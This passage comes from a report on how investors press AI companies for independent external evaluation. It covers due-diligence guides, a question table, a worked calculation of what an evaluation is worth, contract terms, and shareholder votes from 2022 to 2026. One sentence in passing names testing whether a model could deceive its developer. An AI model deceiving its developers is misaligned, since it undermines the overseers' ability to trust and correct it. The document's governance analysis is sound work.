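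Publishing principles is also much easier than letting in an auditor. The World Benchmarking Alliance calls principles a "safe" disclosure. Its later study of 200 technology companies still found too little information about human rights impact assessments, as Sustainable Investor reports. The most relevant example in its account of the coalition's work is Microsoft, which hired the law firm Foley Hoag to carry out an independent assessment after shareholders complained that government agencies were using the company's products to violate human rights. Microsoft published the assessment's scope, methods and findings. Foley Hoag examined human rights rather than the technical safety of a model, but shareholders had obtained a public external evaluation.

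In Canada, the nonprofit SHARE negotiates with companies on behalf of investors. Its 2026 briefing, *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, by Makinde and Lee, lists ten subjects that investors should raise, including "internal and external auditing", which covers both a company's controls over AI and the trustworthiness of the systems' results. Makinde and Lee report successes at four companies. Open Text and Lightspeed, two Canadian software companies, amended board committee charters to include AI risks, and Open Text, Kinaxis and Cognizant strengthened human rights commitments that apply to their AI. Makinde and Lee say only that SHARE contributed to most of these changes, and none of them involved hiring an outside evaluator.

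### What funds ask in practice

A fund's policy document doesn't show whether the fund has asked companies about external evaluation of their AI, or how it has voted on proposals. The California State Teachers' Retirement System is one of the large US pension funds that don't mention AI in their voting policies, but in 2025 it met executives of 18 companies to discuss how AI would affect their workers. Connecticut's state pension funds are also asking companies about AI and jobs, though a fund that raises AI with companies may not be interested in who tests it.

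Some funds publish the subjects of their meetings with companies, which gives a better idea of their priorities. Fidelity International, a leader of the World Benchmarking Alliance's coalition, questioned 31 Australian companies about strategy, board oversight, risk management, ethical safeguards and effects on workers, according to Hargreaves Lansdown. External evaluation was not one of the five topics, although it could have come up under risk management. Royal London describes conversations with Amazon, Intuit and Visa but does not mention asking any of them for an outside test. Intuit said it followed ISO/IEC 42001, and Royal London encouraged the company to show how the standard shaped its practices.

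The *Responsible Investments Report 2025* gives clients more detail. It describes how an investor unhappy with Amazon's slow progress on human and workers' rights voted against the chief executive, opened discussions with board committees and supported an independent AI assessment at the company. Clients of other funds can ask their managers which companies they questioned about external evaluation, what the companies answered, and what the managers did if the answer was poor.

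## Due diligence: questions, contract terms and their effect on an investment decision

An investor's questions about external evaluation carry more weight before buying into a company than after, because the investor can still decline to invest. Due diligence is the set of checks an investor makes before committing money and repeats while holding the investment. Several organisations have published guides to due diligence on AI, but most give little space to outside testing.

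### What the published guides ask about outside testing

*The intersection of Responsible AI and ESG* (2024), by the Australian fund manager Alphinity and Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, is one of the more detailed guides for investors in listed companies. Investors using it work out which uses of AI matter at a company, score the company on ten governance indicators and then, if necessary, question its AI specialists in depth. The indicators include a director with technology experience, a public AI policy and internal tracking of AI incidents. None of them requires external testing, so a company could score ten out of ten with only internal testing.

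The in-depth stage includes a question about whether the company involves independent experts in evaluating its models. But Alphinity and CSIRO suggest asking all 42 questions of companies that have high-risk uses of AI and did badly on the ten indicators, so a company with good paperwork may never have to answer it. In their worked example, a consumer company scores five out of ten and does poorly on privacy, partly because it shows little evidence of regular auditing. The investor ends up with four requests to make of the company, but the example doesn't cover whether to buy the shares or what to pay for them.

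The World Economic Forum's *Responsible AI Playbook for Investors* (2024), written with the research institute of a large Canadian pension investor, suggests independent audits of a company's AI systems, guidelines and risk management as one of the objectives for meetings with boards. But the supporting tools are mixed, ranging from ISO standards to AI Verify, a testing kit that a company can run on itself.

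*Responsible AI Framework* (Wan and Jacobsen, 2025), a guide for the fund manager Redwheel, makes AI audits a separate step, with companies expected to audit before launch, repeat the audits and report the findings. It describes well when to audit, but it accepts internal audits as well as external ones. The OECD published due diligence guidance for AI in February 2026. The guidance is voluntary and written mainly for companies, although it also addresses investors, whom it groups with suppliers of data and computing power, according to the law firm Freshfields. It mentions independent audits as one way for a company to track its own progress.

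Some guides for venture investors deal more directly with whether to invest. The World Economic Forum describes one by the consultancy TechBetter, in which the investor rates a start-up's AI risks and its ability to manage them, then decides whether the company is eligible for investment. Radical Ventures, a fund that specialises in AI, has published a free tool for scoring each threat by likelihood and severity. Both help investors make their own assessment but do not replace one by a specialist.

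UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework* (2026) starts with three questions for a 15-minute call. Can the company give a live demonstration using inputs the investor chooses on the spot? What is its gross margin on AI revenue? Who are its three biggest business customers, and what do they use the product for every day? The demonstration is a small external test. It might expose a company that uses people to do the work it attributes to AI, but a system can perform well for fifteen minutes and still leak its customers' data.

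Many venture investors would struggle to judge anything more technical. In *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026), 73% of 56 venture investors thought companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. Yet only 14% rated their own firm's assessment of AI risk as good, and only 27% thought they had enough in-house expertise, according to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*. The organisers sent the survey to networks of investors interested in responsible or impact investing, so the average venture fund is probably less prepared. An outside evaluator can provide the missing expertise, but somebody at the fund still has to understand the report.

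### A list of questions

A company that has had a serious evaluation should be able to answer most of the questions below in one meeting. The sample answers are invented.

| Question | Strong answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluated you? | A named team that has published work on this kind of risk | "Leading independent experts" |
| Who chose them, and who paid? | Our independent directors chose them from three candidates, and the fee didn't depend on the result | Our product team hired a consultancy that also sells our software |
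| What access did they have? | Six weeks with a version that had no safeguards, plus test logs and five staff interviews; we refused two requests, and the report lists them | The same access as a customer, for four days |
| Which systems did they cover? | The model we sell and the stronger one our engineers have used since March | "Our flagship model" |
| What did they find? | Three serious failures, and one area they had no time to test | "No major concerns" |
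| What have you fixed? | Two of the three, and the evaluators retested both; our chief executive accepted the third risk in writing | "We take all findings seriously" |
| What may they publish? | Their own summary, from which we can remove only security details | Whatever we approve |
| When does the result expire? | When we change the model or give it new tools, and in any case after six months | We haven't set a date |

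The investor can also ask whether any evaluator has turned down the job or left before finishing, because a company that hired a respected evaluator may have dropped two stricter ones first. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from picking lenient evaluators this way, along with disclosure of all financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and their auditors. They also want auditors to define their own measures. An evaluator who only confirms that the company ran its chosen tests correctly may miss dangers that those tests don't cover.

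The expiry date of an evaluation matters most to long-term investors. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions are no longer met. A fund that plans to own a company for seven years can't rely on a report from before it bought the shares. It could ask for a new evaluation after each major release or serious incident, and a review of governance every year or two.

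A company may also have a good reason for a poor answer. Publishing details of an unrepaired weakness would help attackers, and disclosure rules may prevent a listed company from sharing an important finding with only one investor. The investor can then ask the evaluator to confirm in writing that the company's summary is fair. Total secrecy is harder to defend in a private deal because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, companies routinely show confidential material to potential acquirers, financial auditors and security testers under controlled terms.

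### Companies that buy their models from others

A company that licenses a model can be held to the same eight questions, but about the product it has built. Makinde and Lee suggest asking such companies how they take responsible AI into account when they choose suppliers. Many will have no answer ready. Alphinity and CSIRO found that many of the companies they interviewed had not considered managing AI risk through purchasing, and the AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) lists limited controls on third-party data among its findings. An investor could ask:

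- Has outside evidence about a model ever made you reject a supplier?
- Who outside the company has tested the finished product on the actual job?
- How much notice will the supplier give before it changes the model, and what will you retest?
- Who pays if the model causes a loss?
- How long would it take you to switch to another supplier?

An insurer that uses AI to assess claims gives a strong answer to the second question if it had a university team run 5,000 old claims through the system, learned that the system underpaid claims written in poor English, and delayed the launch until a retest found no problems. It gives a weak answer if it says that its supplier is a market leader with excellent safety scores. Sometimes the law already requires an external evaluation. Wan and Jacobsen note that New York City requires independent audits of AI systems used for employment decisions, so a large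 employer there may have a report to show.

An AI model that is harmless to the public can still lose shareholders money. The World Economic Forum cites the property company Zillow, which lost about $881 million on its home-buying business in 2021 when its models failed to adjust to a cooling housing market. An outside evaluator who checked how the models performed when prices fell might have found the problem, though Zillow's managers would still have had to act on the finding. Tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons would have been irrelevant.

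Tomei and colleagues report that some AI suppliers have granted unlimited indemnities, meaning promises to pay a customer's losses from certain claims, to keep up their sales. An indemnity shifts those losses to the supplier, but it isn't evidence that the product works, and it won't win back customers who have left.

The question about switching tests how dependent the company is. *Frequently Asked Questions*, by the law firm Orrick, lists a target's key third-party AI dependencies as something for buyers to check. The Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) introduces a toolkit that covers the risk of lock-in to one supplier. An investor with many holdings can also count how many of its companies use the same model. If thirty do, one defect could affect all of them, and Tomei and colleagues warn that failures in shared models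 could spread across industries. In a 2025 survey of pension funds and others who invest through venture funds, three out of four worried about systemic AI risks across their managers' portfolios, according to ImpactAlpha's *Investing with AI, investing in AI*.

### What an evaluation is worth to a buyer

An invented example shows when the answers are worth paying for. An investor can buy a stake in an AI company for $100 million. If the company is sound, the investor gains $8 million. If it has a hidden defect, the investor loses $50 million. The investor thinks there is a 20% chance of a defect. Without an evaluation, the expected result of buying is:

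0.8 × $8 million − 0.2 × $50 million = −$3.6 million

The investor should therefore refuse, and ends up with nothing gained or lost.

Now suppose an outsider evaluates the company first, and the investor buys only if it passes. The evaluation catches 70% of defects but also fails 5% of sound companies by mistake. The investor buys a sound company with probability 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%, and a defective one with probability 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. The expected result is:

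0.76 × $8 million − 0.06 × $50 million = $3.08 million

The alternative was worth nothing, so the evaluation is worth $3.08 million. The next table compares it with an evaluation that catches only 30% of defects and has the same share of false alarms.

| | Buying without an evaluation | Buying on a pass, 70% caught | Buying on a pass, 30% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from a sound company | $6.40 million | $6.08 million | $6.08 million |
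| Expected loss from a defective company | $10 million | $3 million | $7 million |
| Expected result | −$3.6 million | $3.08 million | −$0.92 million |
| Chance that the company bought is defective | 20% | 7% | 16% |
| Value of the evaluation | – | $3.08 million | Nothing |

The weaker evaluation catches some defects, but it is worthless to this investor. At these stakes, buying makes sense only if the chance of a defect is below about 14%, and a pass from the weaker evaluator leaves it at 16%. Buying on a pass would still lose money on average, so the investor should refuse whatever the result. An evaluation would have to catch at least 39% of defects to be worth anything to this investor.

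The investor should prefer a strict evaluator. If false alarms rose from 5% to 20%, the value of the better evaluation would fall by $0.96 million, about as much as if it caught 60% of defects instead of 70%. The company prefers a lenient evaluator because it loses the investment if it fails the evaluation, so it matters a great deal who chose the evaluator.

The result also depends on the investor's initial estimate of the chance of a defect. If that estimate were 10%, buying without an evaluation would gain an expected $2.2 million. The better evaluation would then add $3.14 million and the weaker one $1.14 million, since even a weak test sometimes prevents a mistake.

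Investors won't know exactly what share of defects an evaluator catches, but the answers to the questions above allow a rough estimate, because evaluators with more time, better access and no reason to please the company are likely to catch more. The most basic AI audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. In this example, it would be well worth the fee if it caught 70% of defects, but not if it caught 30%. Several investors in the same funding round could split the fee.

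### From the answers to a decision

An investor who gets poor answers can refuse to buy, and in the example that is the right decision unless something else changes, such as the price falling. Without any evaluation, the investor would break even at $96.4 million. If the company has passed the weaker evaluation, a discount of just over $1 million is enough to break even. At $98 million, that evaluation would be worth $880,000 to the investor, though it was worth nothing at the full price.

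A company that would rather accept a large discount than let in an outside evaluator may know what the evaluator would find, so the investor should raise its estimate of the risk and perhaps ask for a larger discount. Buyers of listed shares usually can't negotiate, but they can lower the maximum price they will pay and wait for the shares to reach it.

Halving the stake in the unevaluated company only halves the expected loss, to $1.8 million. A smaller stake makes sense when the purchase is expected to make money but the fund could not bear the worst result. If the company passes the better evaluator's test, the investor can expect to gain about $3.8 million, with a 7% chance of losing $50 million. A $5 billion fund might accept that risk, while a $200 million fund might want only a quarter of the stake.

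Some investors buy first and press for an evaluation afterwards. Suppose the company agrees, the evaluator catches 70% of defects, and early repairs cut the investor's loss on each defect caught from $50 million to $10 million. Leaving aside the cost of false alarms, the expected gain is then $2 million. If the company refuses, the expected loss is still $3.6 million. Before buying, the investor would need to be about 64% sure that the company will agree, which is optimistic for someone with a small holding. An index fund has to buy, so engagement is its only choice of the five.

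The remaining option is to buy on conditions, which is mostly open to investors in private companies.

### Contract terms in private deals

Private investors normally ask a company for representations and warranties, which are statements of fact in the contract. If one is false, the investor can claim compensation. Orrick's *AI, Risk, and Reps* (2026) reports that the model contracts of the American and British venture capital associations now include such statements about AI, reflecting investors' interest in governance, data use and legal compliance. An investor could add a statement that the company has handed over every outside evaluation from the past two years. Suing a start-up over a false statement is unattractive because the damages may come out of the money the investor has just put in. The statement is more useful before signing, when the company has to list any exceptions and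 may disclose a report it had withheld.

An investor can make the example's rule, to buy only on a pass, a closing condition, meaning it must be met before the investor pays. The contract needs to specify the evaluator, the systems to be evaluated, the access the evaluator will have, and who decides what counts as a pass. Otherwise the two sides will argue about these terms when the company most needs the money. Timing is also a difficulty, because even a basic audit takes weeks and a popular start-up can often find another investor who will pay sooner.

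Staged funding eases this problem by splitting the payment. If the investor in the example pays $25 million now and $75 million after a pass from the better evaluator, the expected result is a gain of $1.41 million. That is less than the $3.08 million from waiting, but the company gets some money immediately. With half the money paid at the start, the expected result is a loss of $260,000, so the first payment has to be fairly small. (The sums assume that the second payment buys shares at the original price.)

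Even the most sought-after AI companies sometimes accept such terms. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead a two-stage funding round of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. SoftBank could reduce the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not change its corporate structure by the end of the year. An investor offering as much money could similarly make part of its funding depend on an external evaluation.

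After the deal closes, the investor depends on information rights, covenants and perhaps a board seat. Information rights usually cover accounts and budgets, so an investor who wants full evaluation reports and prompt notice of serious incidents has to ask for them separately. Information rights often go only to the larger investors and end when the company lists its shares. A covenant is a promise about future conduct. One on evaluation might read: "Before releasing a substantially more capable model, the company will obtain an evaluation from a firm its independent directors have approved, and give those directors the full report." If the company breaks this promise and nothing bad happens, the investor will struggle to prove a loss, so it helps to attach a consequence, such as the right to withhold the next payment.

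A board seat is the only term that lets an investor's appointee read the evaluator's report before a release and vote to delay the release. But the other directors can easily outvote a single appointee, who owes duties to the company rather than to the fund. Some investors instead accept an observer's seat, which lets them attend board meetings without voting. An observer can still ask questions about the evaluation, such as why the evaluator had only four days.

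According to the World Economic Forum, Radical Ventures' term sheets ask start-ups to commit to working with the fund on guidelines for responsible AI. A term sheet outlines a deal and is mostly not binding, so the commitment needs to be repeated in the final contract to have much force. The commitment also doesn't require any outside testing. Other funds may have gone further, but venture contracts rarely become public.

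### Safety ratings and box-ticking

Before a meeting, an investor can look up public ratings of AI companies. The best known is probably the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. A panel of experts grades leading developers, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. The index is free, and an investor can use it to ask one developer why a rival discloses more.

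The grades are a poor basis for setting a price. The panel has no deep access to the companies' systems, so a company can raise its grade by publishing more without becoming any safer, and one that does good work in private may be graded too low. An investor also can't tell from a C+ whether the chance of a costly defect is 5% or 25%. The grades are most useful for adjusting the starting guess in the example, before anyone pays for an evaluation. They don't help much with a bank or a retailer, because the index covers only developers, though the benchmarks that Railpen recommends can fill part of the gap.

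Ratings and question lists both encourage box-ticking. Once companies know the eight questions, their lawyers can prepare good answers, and an evaluator can sell a service just thorough enough to support those answers. Brundage and colleagues warn of this danger in frontier AI auditing, and suggest that investors, insurers and others pay for independent, public analysis of how good the audits and auditors are. ReframeVenture, which helped develop the toolkit on supplier lock-in, tells venture funds that the toolkit is not a form to send directly to founders.

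Investors can make prepared answers less useful by asking for documents and speaking to the evaluator without the company present. It also helps to follow one finding in detail, from the evaluator's notes to the repair and the retest, instead of covering all eight questions lightly. To avoid box-ticking themselves, investors can write down beforehand which answers would make them refuse to invest or pay less. If the fund would buy at the same price whatever the company said, then by the example's measure the evaluation is worth nothing to the fund, however many defects the evaluator can catch.

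## Voting records: shareholder proposals on AI assessment, 2022 to 2026

Investors in listed companies can seldom require an evaluation by contract, so many have used shareholder proposals to ask about AI. US shareholders have voted on about fifty AI proposals since the start of 2023 and passed none. In most, investors asked the company to write a report about itself. In a smaller number, they asked for an assessment by an independent third party, usually of harm to human rights rather than of what an AI model can do.

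### How much support AI proposals get

*Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals* (Cave, O'Brien and Hearon, 2024) covers 23 AI proposals that shareholders submitted to US companies between January 2023 and June 2024. The filers withdrew three, and shareholders voted on seven in 2023 and 13 in the first half of 2024. Support was highest at Netflix (43.3%) and Apple (37.5%). The AFL-CIO, the main US trade-union federation, filed both of those proposals, asking each company to report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it had adopted. In December 2024, a proposal that Microsoft report on the data it uses for AI got just over 36% support.

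Support has since dropped. Majority Action counted 18 votes on AI proposals in the 2025 season. Eight got more than 20% independent support, which excludes insiders' shares, and five got more than 30%. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (Mishra, 2026) reports that average support as a share of all votes was 10.4% by mid-2025 and 7.8% in the first half of 2026, when 13 proposals were on ballots. Gibson Dunn's average for 2026 was almost the same, although it counted only six votes. Mishra's figures come from ISS, which also includes proposals about the climate effects of AI data centres.

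Environmental and social proposals are a fairer comparison for AI proposals than shareholder proposals of all kinds. They averaged 9.7% support, or 15.2% without those from conservative groups that oppose such causes, so AI proposals did about half as well as the rest of that group. Shareholder proposals of all kinds averaged 27.9%, according to Broadridge, a company that processes shareholder votes, but that figure includes popular requests about shareholders' own rights. Proposals to elect every director every year, for example, averaged 82.7% in 2026.

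Founders' votes also lower the recorded support for AI proposals. PRI, a UN-supported investor network, keeps a database of shareholder proposals. PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* gives 9.93% support for a 2025 request about the data Meta uses for AI. The same request got 10.79% at Amazon, according to PRI's *Report on data usage oversight in AI offerings at AMAZON.COM, INC*. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of Meta's votes, while Jeff Bezos has about 9% of Amazon's. If both voted no, the request got about 25% of the other votes at Meta and 12% at Amazon.

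This matters for the trend as well. Westcott (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review*, gives five results from 2026 on how companies develop or oversee AI, all of them at Alphabet or Meta. They average 8.3%, or about 18% without the founders. The same adjustment raises the average for the first half of 2024 from 19% to 27%. Outside investors' support therefore fell by about a third, not by more than half as the totals suggest. (These estimates, like those below, use the founders' recent holdings and assume that they opposed every proposal and that everyone voted.)

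Some of the fall has little to do with AI. By Westcott's count, the proxy adviser ISS supported 43% of environmental and social proposals in 2024 but only 10% in 2025 and 13% in 2026. In *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals*, Raimonde (2026) also mentions disappointing results and a political backlash.

### What the proposals ask for

The table sorts the 13 votes from the first half of 2024 by what the filers requested. The last column leaves out founders and, at Paramount, a shareholder with 77% of the shares.

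| Request | Votes held | Average share of all votes | Estimated average among other shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company report on its AI use and ethical guidelines | 4 | 27% | 29% |
| Independent third-party report on human rights risks | 4 | 17% | 29% |
| Company report on AI misinformation | 2 | 17% | 40% |
| Company report on effects on workers | 1 | 19% | 19% |
| New AI duties for a board committee | 2 | 9% | 13% |

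Asking for a report by an outsider rather than the company does not seem to reduce a proposal's support by much. Proposals for company reports did better in the published totals, but the difference disappears once the founders' votes are excluded. Filers had asked for outside reports at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, and for company reports on AI use mostly at companies without a controlling shareholder. The evidence is weak because there were four votes of each kind, at different companies and on different subjects.

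The requests to change a board committee received the least support. Cave and colleagues think most investors find such requests too prescriptive. Alphabet's shareholders gave a similar one 3.7% support in 2026.

Some filers, mostly in Canada, have asked for a policy instead. MÉDAC, a Quebec investor rights group, urged 14 companies, including banks and grocery chains, to sign the federal government's AI code of conduct. Shareholders at nine of them voted the proposal down, according to *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (McLauchlan, 2026). In June 2026, Shopify's shareholders rejected a proposal from SHARE, acting for the United Church of Canada's pension plan, for a policy on using AI in line with human rights and international standards. SHARE had expected to lose because the company's chief executive holds a special founder's share with 40% of the votes.

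A proposal's subject and its filer's politics also affect the vote. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked Alphabet and Meta in 2026 to strengthen privacy protections for data used in AI. ISS supported both requests, and they got 12.3% and 10.2% of the vote, more than similar proposals from left-leaning investors at Alphabet. But at Microsoft in December 2025, a request for a report on censorship in generative AI got 0.69%, and one for an audit of censorship risks in a European security programme got 0.79%.

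### Requests for an independent assessment

Shareholders have been asking for outside assessments of AI for years. By 2024, Harrington Investments, a socially responsible fund manager, had submitted a proposal six years in a row asking Amazon for a third-party report on the human rights risks of its facial recognition software. Below are the main votes since 2024 at the four largest technology companies that build or sell frontier AI. Microsoft is omitted because recent shareholder proposals there asked for reports that the company could write itself.

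| Company and year | Filer | What the outsider would assess | Share of all votes | Estimated independent support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2024 (two proposals) | Harrington Investments; American Baptist Home Mission Society | Risks of facial recognition; whether customers could use Amazon's products for mass surveillance | 16.8% and 19.1% | 18% and 21% |
| Meta, 2024 | Mercy Investment Services, a faith-based investor | Effects of targeted advertising on human rights | 14.5% | 37% |
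| Alphabet, 2024 and 2025 | Apparently SHARE in 2024 | Effects of targeted advertising on human rights | 18.6%, then 14.3% | 39%, then 30% |
| Amazon, 2025 | AFL-CIO | The board's oversight of AI's risks to human rights | 10.3% | 11% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | A member of the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR) | Further steps against AI misinformation | 9.3% | 19% |

The 2024 figures come from Cave and colleagues. The 2025 results are in PRI's *Human Rights Impact of AI Deployment at AMAZON.COM, INC* and PRI's entry on Alphabet. ICCR's *2026 Proxy Resolutions and Voting Guide* lists the Alphabet misinformation proposal among its members' filings.

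None of these assessments would have tested whether a model could help with a cyberattack or deceive its developer. Under Amazon's 2025 proposal, an outsider would have examined the directors rather than the software, which is closer to a governance review than to a model evaluation. Such a review could still be valuable, because a board needs to see test results to act on them.

The wording would also have let the companies decide much of how to comply. The 2025 Alphabet proposal asked for an "independent third-party Human Rights Impact Assessment" at reasonable cost, omitting confidential information, and published by June 2026. It did not specify who would choose the assessor or what internal material the assessor would see, so Alphabet could have met the request by hiring a sympathetic consultant for a few weeks.

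The misinformation proposals at Alphabet allow a rough comparison of different wordings. In 2024 Arjuna Capital, another socially responsible investor, asked Alphabet for a report on the risks and got 17.6%. The ICCR member's version asked the board to commission a third-party assessment of what more the company could do, and appears to be the one that got 9.3% in 2026. The request for a third party may have put some voters off, but ISS opposed the 2026 proposal and support for social proposals in general had fallen since 2024, so the wording may have made no difference.

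Repeated proposals also have to meet the SEC's resubmission thresholds. The targeted advertising request at Alphabet got 14.3% on what appears to have been its third vote. It needed 25% to be protected from exclusion, and it did not return to the ballot in 2026. To reach 25%, it would have needed about 52% of the votes that the founders don't control.

### Palantir: from a letter to a vote

Palantir sells data-analysis software to customers that include military and immigration agencies. In 2026 it faced several requests for an assessment of how those customers use its products. The first came in February, when New York City's comptroller, who helps oversee the city's pension funds, wrote to a Palantir director. *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* (Levine, 2026) asked the board's independent members to commission and oversee an outside assessment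 of the company's work with the Department of Homeland Security.

Two religious investors took related requests to Palantir's annual meeting on 3 June. The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) presented a proposal for an independent third-party report on how Palantir checks whether customers use its defence products to harm human rights, according to Quartr's *Palantir Technologies (PLTR) AGM 2026 summary* (2026). The Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace asked the board to publish a human rights impact assessment of all its products and services. Their request, as given in PRI's *Human Rights Impact Assessment at Palantir Technologies*, did not require an outside assessor, but their supporters campaigned for it as an independent assessment.

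The board opposed both. Management warned that an outside report could be expensive and damage relationships with customers, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Palantir Technologies Inc (PLTR) 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026). The company also pointed to its existing disclosures. Boardroom Alpha, which analyses shareholder votes, thought an independent review might give investors slightly more information but doubted that it could fully audit classified or contractually protected work. Such restrictions also limit external evaluation of AI developers with military customers.

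The Sisters' supporters replied that investors had little insight into how Palantir assessed these risks. They argued in Independent Catholic News (2026) that if the reports about Palantir's technology were wrong, an independent assessment would give the company a chance to correct them. Norges Bank Investment Management announced before the meeting that it would vote for the review, as The Next Web's *Norway's $2.3tn fund backs a human-rights review at Palantir* reported. The Norwegian fund's published expectations on AI already called for independent verification, so in this case its vote matched its policy.

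The Sisters' proposal got 12.47% of all votes. A week later, the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace (2026) reported 56% support among non-insiders. Both figures can be right only if insiders cast about 78% of the votes, so the higher one depends heavily on whom the filers counted as an insider. If they counted fairly, most outside investors wanted the assessment, but the board could still ignore them. By October the Sisters were looking for co-filers for another proposal, which had to be filed by 25 December.

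### Proposals that never reached a vote

Voting records leave out proposals that filers withdrew because the company offered them enough. In March 2024 SHARE withdrew a proposal at the health insurer UnitedHealth after the company promised a report on the ethical guidelines, limits and complaint procedures for its AI. UnitedHealth's sustainability report, published that May, also described an independent assessment of its responsible AI programme. Of the AI withdrawals in these records, this one came closest to producing an outside review. But the promise, as SHARE announced it, did not mention an outside reviewer, so UnitedHealth may have been planning the assessment anyway.

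The AFL-CIO withdrew proposals at Comcast and Disney in the same season after both companies agreed to disclose more about their use of AI. Disney had first tried to exclude the proposal, but SEC staff refused to allow it, as they had at Apple. Apple let its proposal go to a vote and had to publish the result, which was 37.5% support. Cave and colleagues think the companies that settled may plausibly have expected strong support too. If so, the published averages omit some of the proposals that investors liked most, and a low average doesn't show that filers gained little.

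Settlements became rarer in 2026, which Mishra thinks is partly because companies are less willing to negotiate when they expect a low vote. In Canada, MÉDAC withdrew some of its AI proposals after talks with companies including Power Corporation of Canada.

Companies can also keep a proposal off the ballot. Amazon excluded seven of the 13 proposals its shareholders submitted for 2026. One of them, which ICCR lists as "Alignment of AI Sales and Development with Responsible AI Approach", would have shown what investors thought of the company's own AI commitments. The SOC Investment Group, a union-backed investor coalition, urged shareholders to vote against several directors for excluding that proposal and two others without meaningful discussion. Those directors, with ISS's support, still won 90% to 94% of the vote.

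Amazon's shareholders rejected a proposal for a worker-oriented AI advisory council, according to Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) AGM 2026 summary* (2026).

### Do companies already disclose enough?

Boards nearly always recommend voting against AI proposals, usually arguing that the company's policies and disclosures already address the filer's concern. They also warn that a report could reveal the company's strategy. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's board opposed all six shareholder proposals in 2024, citing existing programmes and safeguards in each area.

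Shopify's board called SHARE's request for an AI policy a "solution in search of a problem". It argued that Shopify's contracts and terms of service already set clear limits on AI, and that a policy document would be detached from how the company works. Dolapo Makinde of SHARE replied that contracts and terms don't let shareholders judge how the company manages the risks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Shopify shareholders shoot down proposal to create AI policy* (2026). Shopify could be right that a generic policy would change nothing, but an outsider would still need to check its claim that it understands AI deeply and builds responsibly.

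Arjuna Capital made similar requests about AI misinformation at three companies within about six months. ISS and Glass Lewis advised against the one at Microsoft because they thought the company had already disclosed enough, and it got 21% of the vote in December 2023, according to Fortune (2024). Estimated support among independent shareholders was 37% at Alphabet and 43% at Meta. The estimates are rough, but the difference is large, and it suggests that investors judge the quality of what each company has already published as well as the request itself.

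However, a company can disclose a process that looks thorough but doesn't work. The investors behind a proposal on Microsoft's human rights checks say Microsoft did this. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), Microsoft's first review failed to identify the Israeli military's misuse of its technology. A second review, begun after press reports, found that the military had used Microsoft's cloud to store mass surveillance data on Palestinians. The investors complain that the summary Microsoft published in June 2026 did not explain the review's methods or specific findings.

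Investors first put a proposal to a vote at Microsoft's latest annual meeting, on 5 December 2025, asking the company to report on how well it prevents, identifies and addresses customers' misuse of its AI and cloud services. A month earlier, Microsoft had announced stronger human rights checks and a new portal for technology reviews, according to Boardroom Alpha. The timing suggests that the proposal may have had some effect before the vote, although Microsoft was also facing protests.

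The proposal got 26.34% of the vote, and another, about data centres in countries with poor human rights records, got 27.48% (Microsoft, 2025). Insiders hold less than 1% of Microsoft's votes, so about a quarter of outside investors were not satisfied with what the company already did. Support for the request about AI data fell to 13.36%, from just over 36% a year earlier. A change of recommendation by a proxy adviser, or of policy at a few very large funds, seems a more likely explanation than such a large improvement in Microsoft's handling of data within a year.

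Microsoft's shareholders will vote on the human rights proposal again on 8 December 2026. The 56 filers together own more than $300 million of shares, compared with $80 million for the previous year's 60. The proposal would not be binding even if it passed, and Microsoft could write the report itself. Microsoft has also agreed to preserve shareholders' right to submit proposals through 2027, whatever the SEC decides about its own rule (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). Investors who want to ask for an outside evaluation can therefore still submit proposals to at least one large AI company.

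### No vote on frontier model testing

The lists of AI proposals published by ISS, Cave and colleagues, Westcott and ICCR include no request for outsiders to test a frontier model for catastrophic risks or to audit a developer's safety practices as a whole. Mishra's list of subjects for 2022 to 2025 ranges from child safety and targeted advertising to weapons and water. ICCR's 2026 guide comes a little closer, with proposals on the use of AI in weapons and on defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks, but these concern how people use AI rather than testing models before release.

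One reason is probably that unions, churches and socially responsible funds have submitted most AI proposals, and they have concentrated on jobs, privacy and human rights, where they have experience and can point to people already harmed. Another is that the developers best known for frontier models were private. OpenAI still is, and an investor who bought Anthropic shares at the November 2026 listing cannot meet the SEC rule's one-year holding requirement before November 2027, if the rule is still in force then.

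Neither reason prevents a filing at Alphabet, Meta, Amazon or Microsoft, where many investors have held shares for years. Until someone files one, the closest guide to the likely vote is the record of proposals for human rights assessments, which won the support of between about 11% and 39% of outside investors at Amazon, Meta and Alphabet in 2024 and 2025. A request for model testing could do better if investors saw a clearer financial risk, or worse if they decided that the developer's existing outside tests were enough.

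## Studies of other campaigns: whether shareholder pressure produces audits and change

Shareholders do not seem to have voted yet on an audit of frontier AI safety, so the best evidence of what such a campaign might achieve comes from campaigns on other subjects. Economists have studied thousands of private requests and shareholder votes, and two ran an experiment on 1,227 companies. Investors have also obtained independent audits of civil rights, labour relations and human rights at large US companies, but it is often hard to tell how much those audits changed.

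### How often companies do what investors ask

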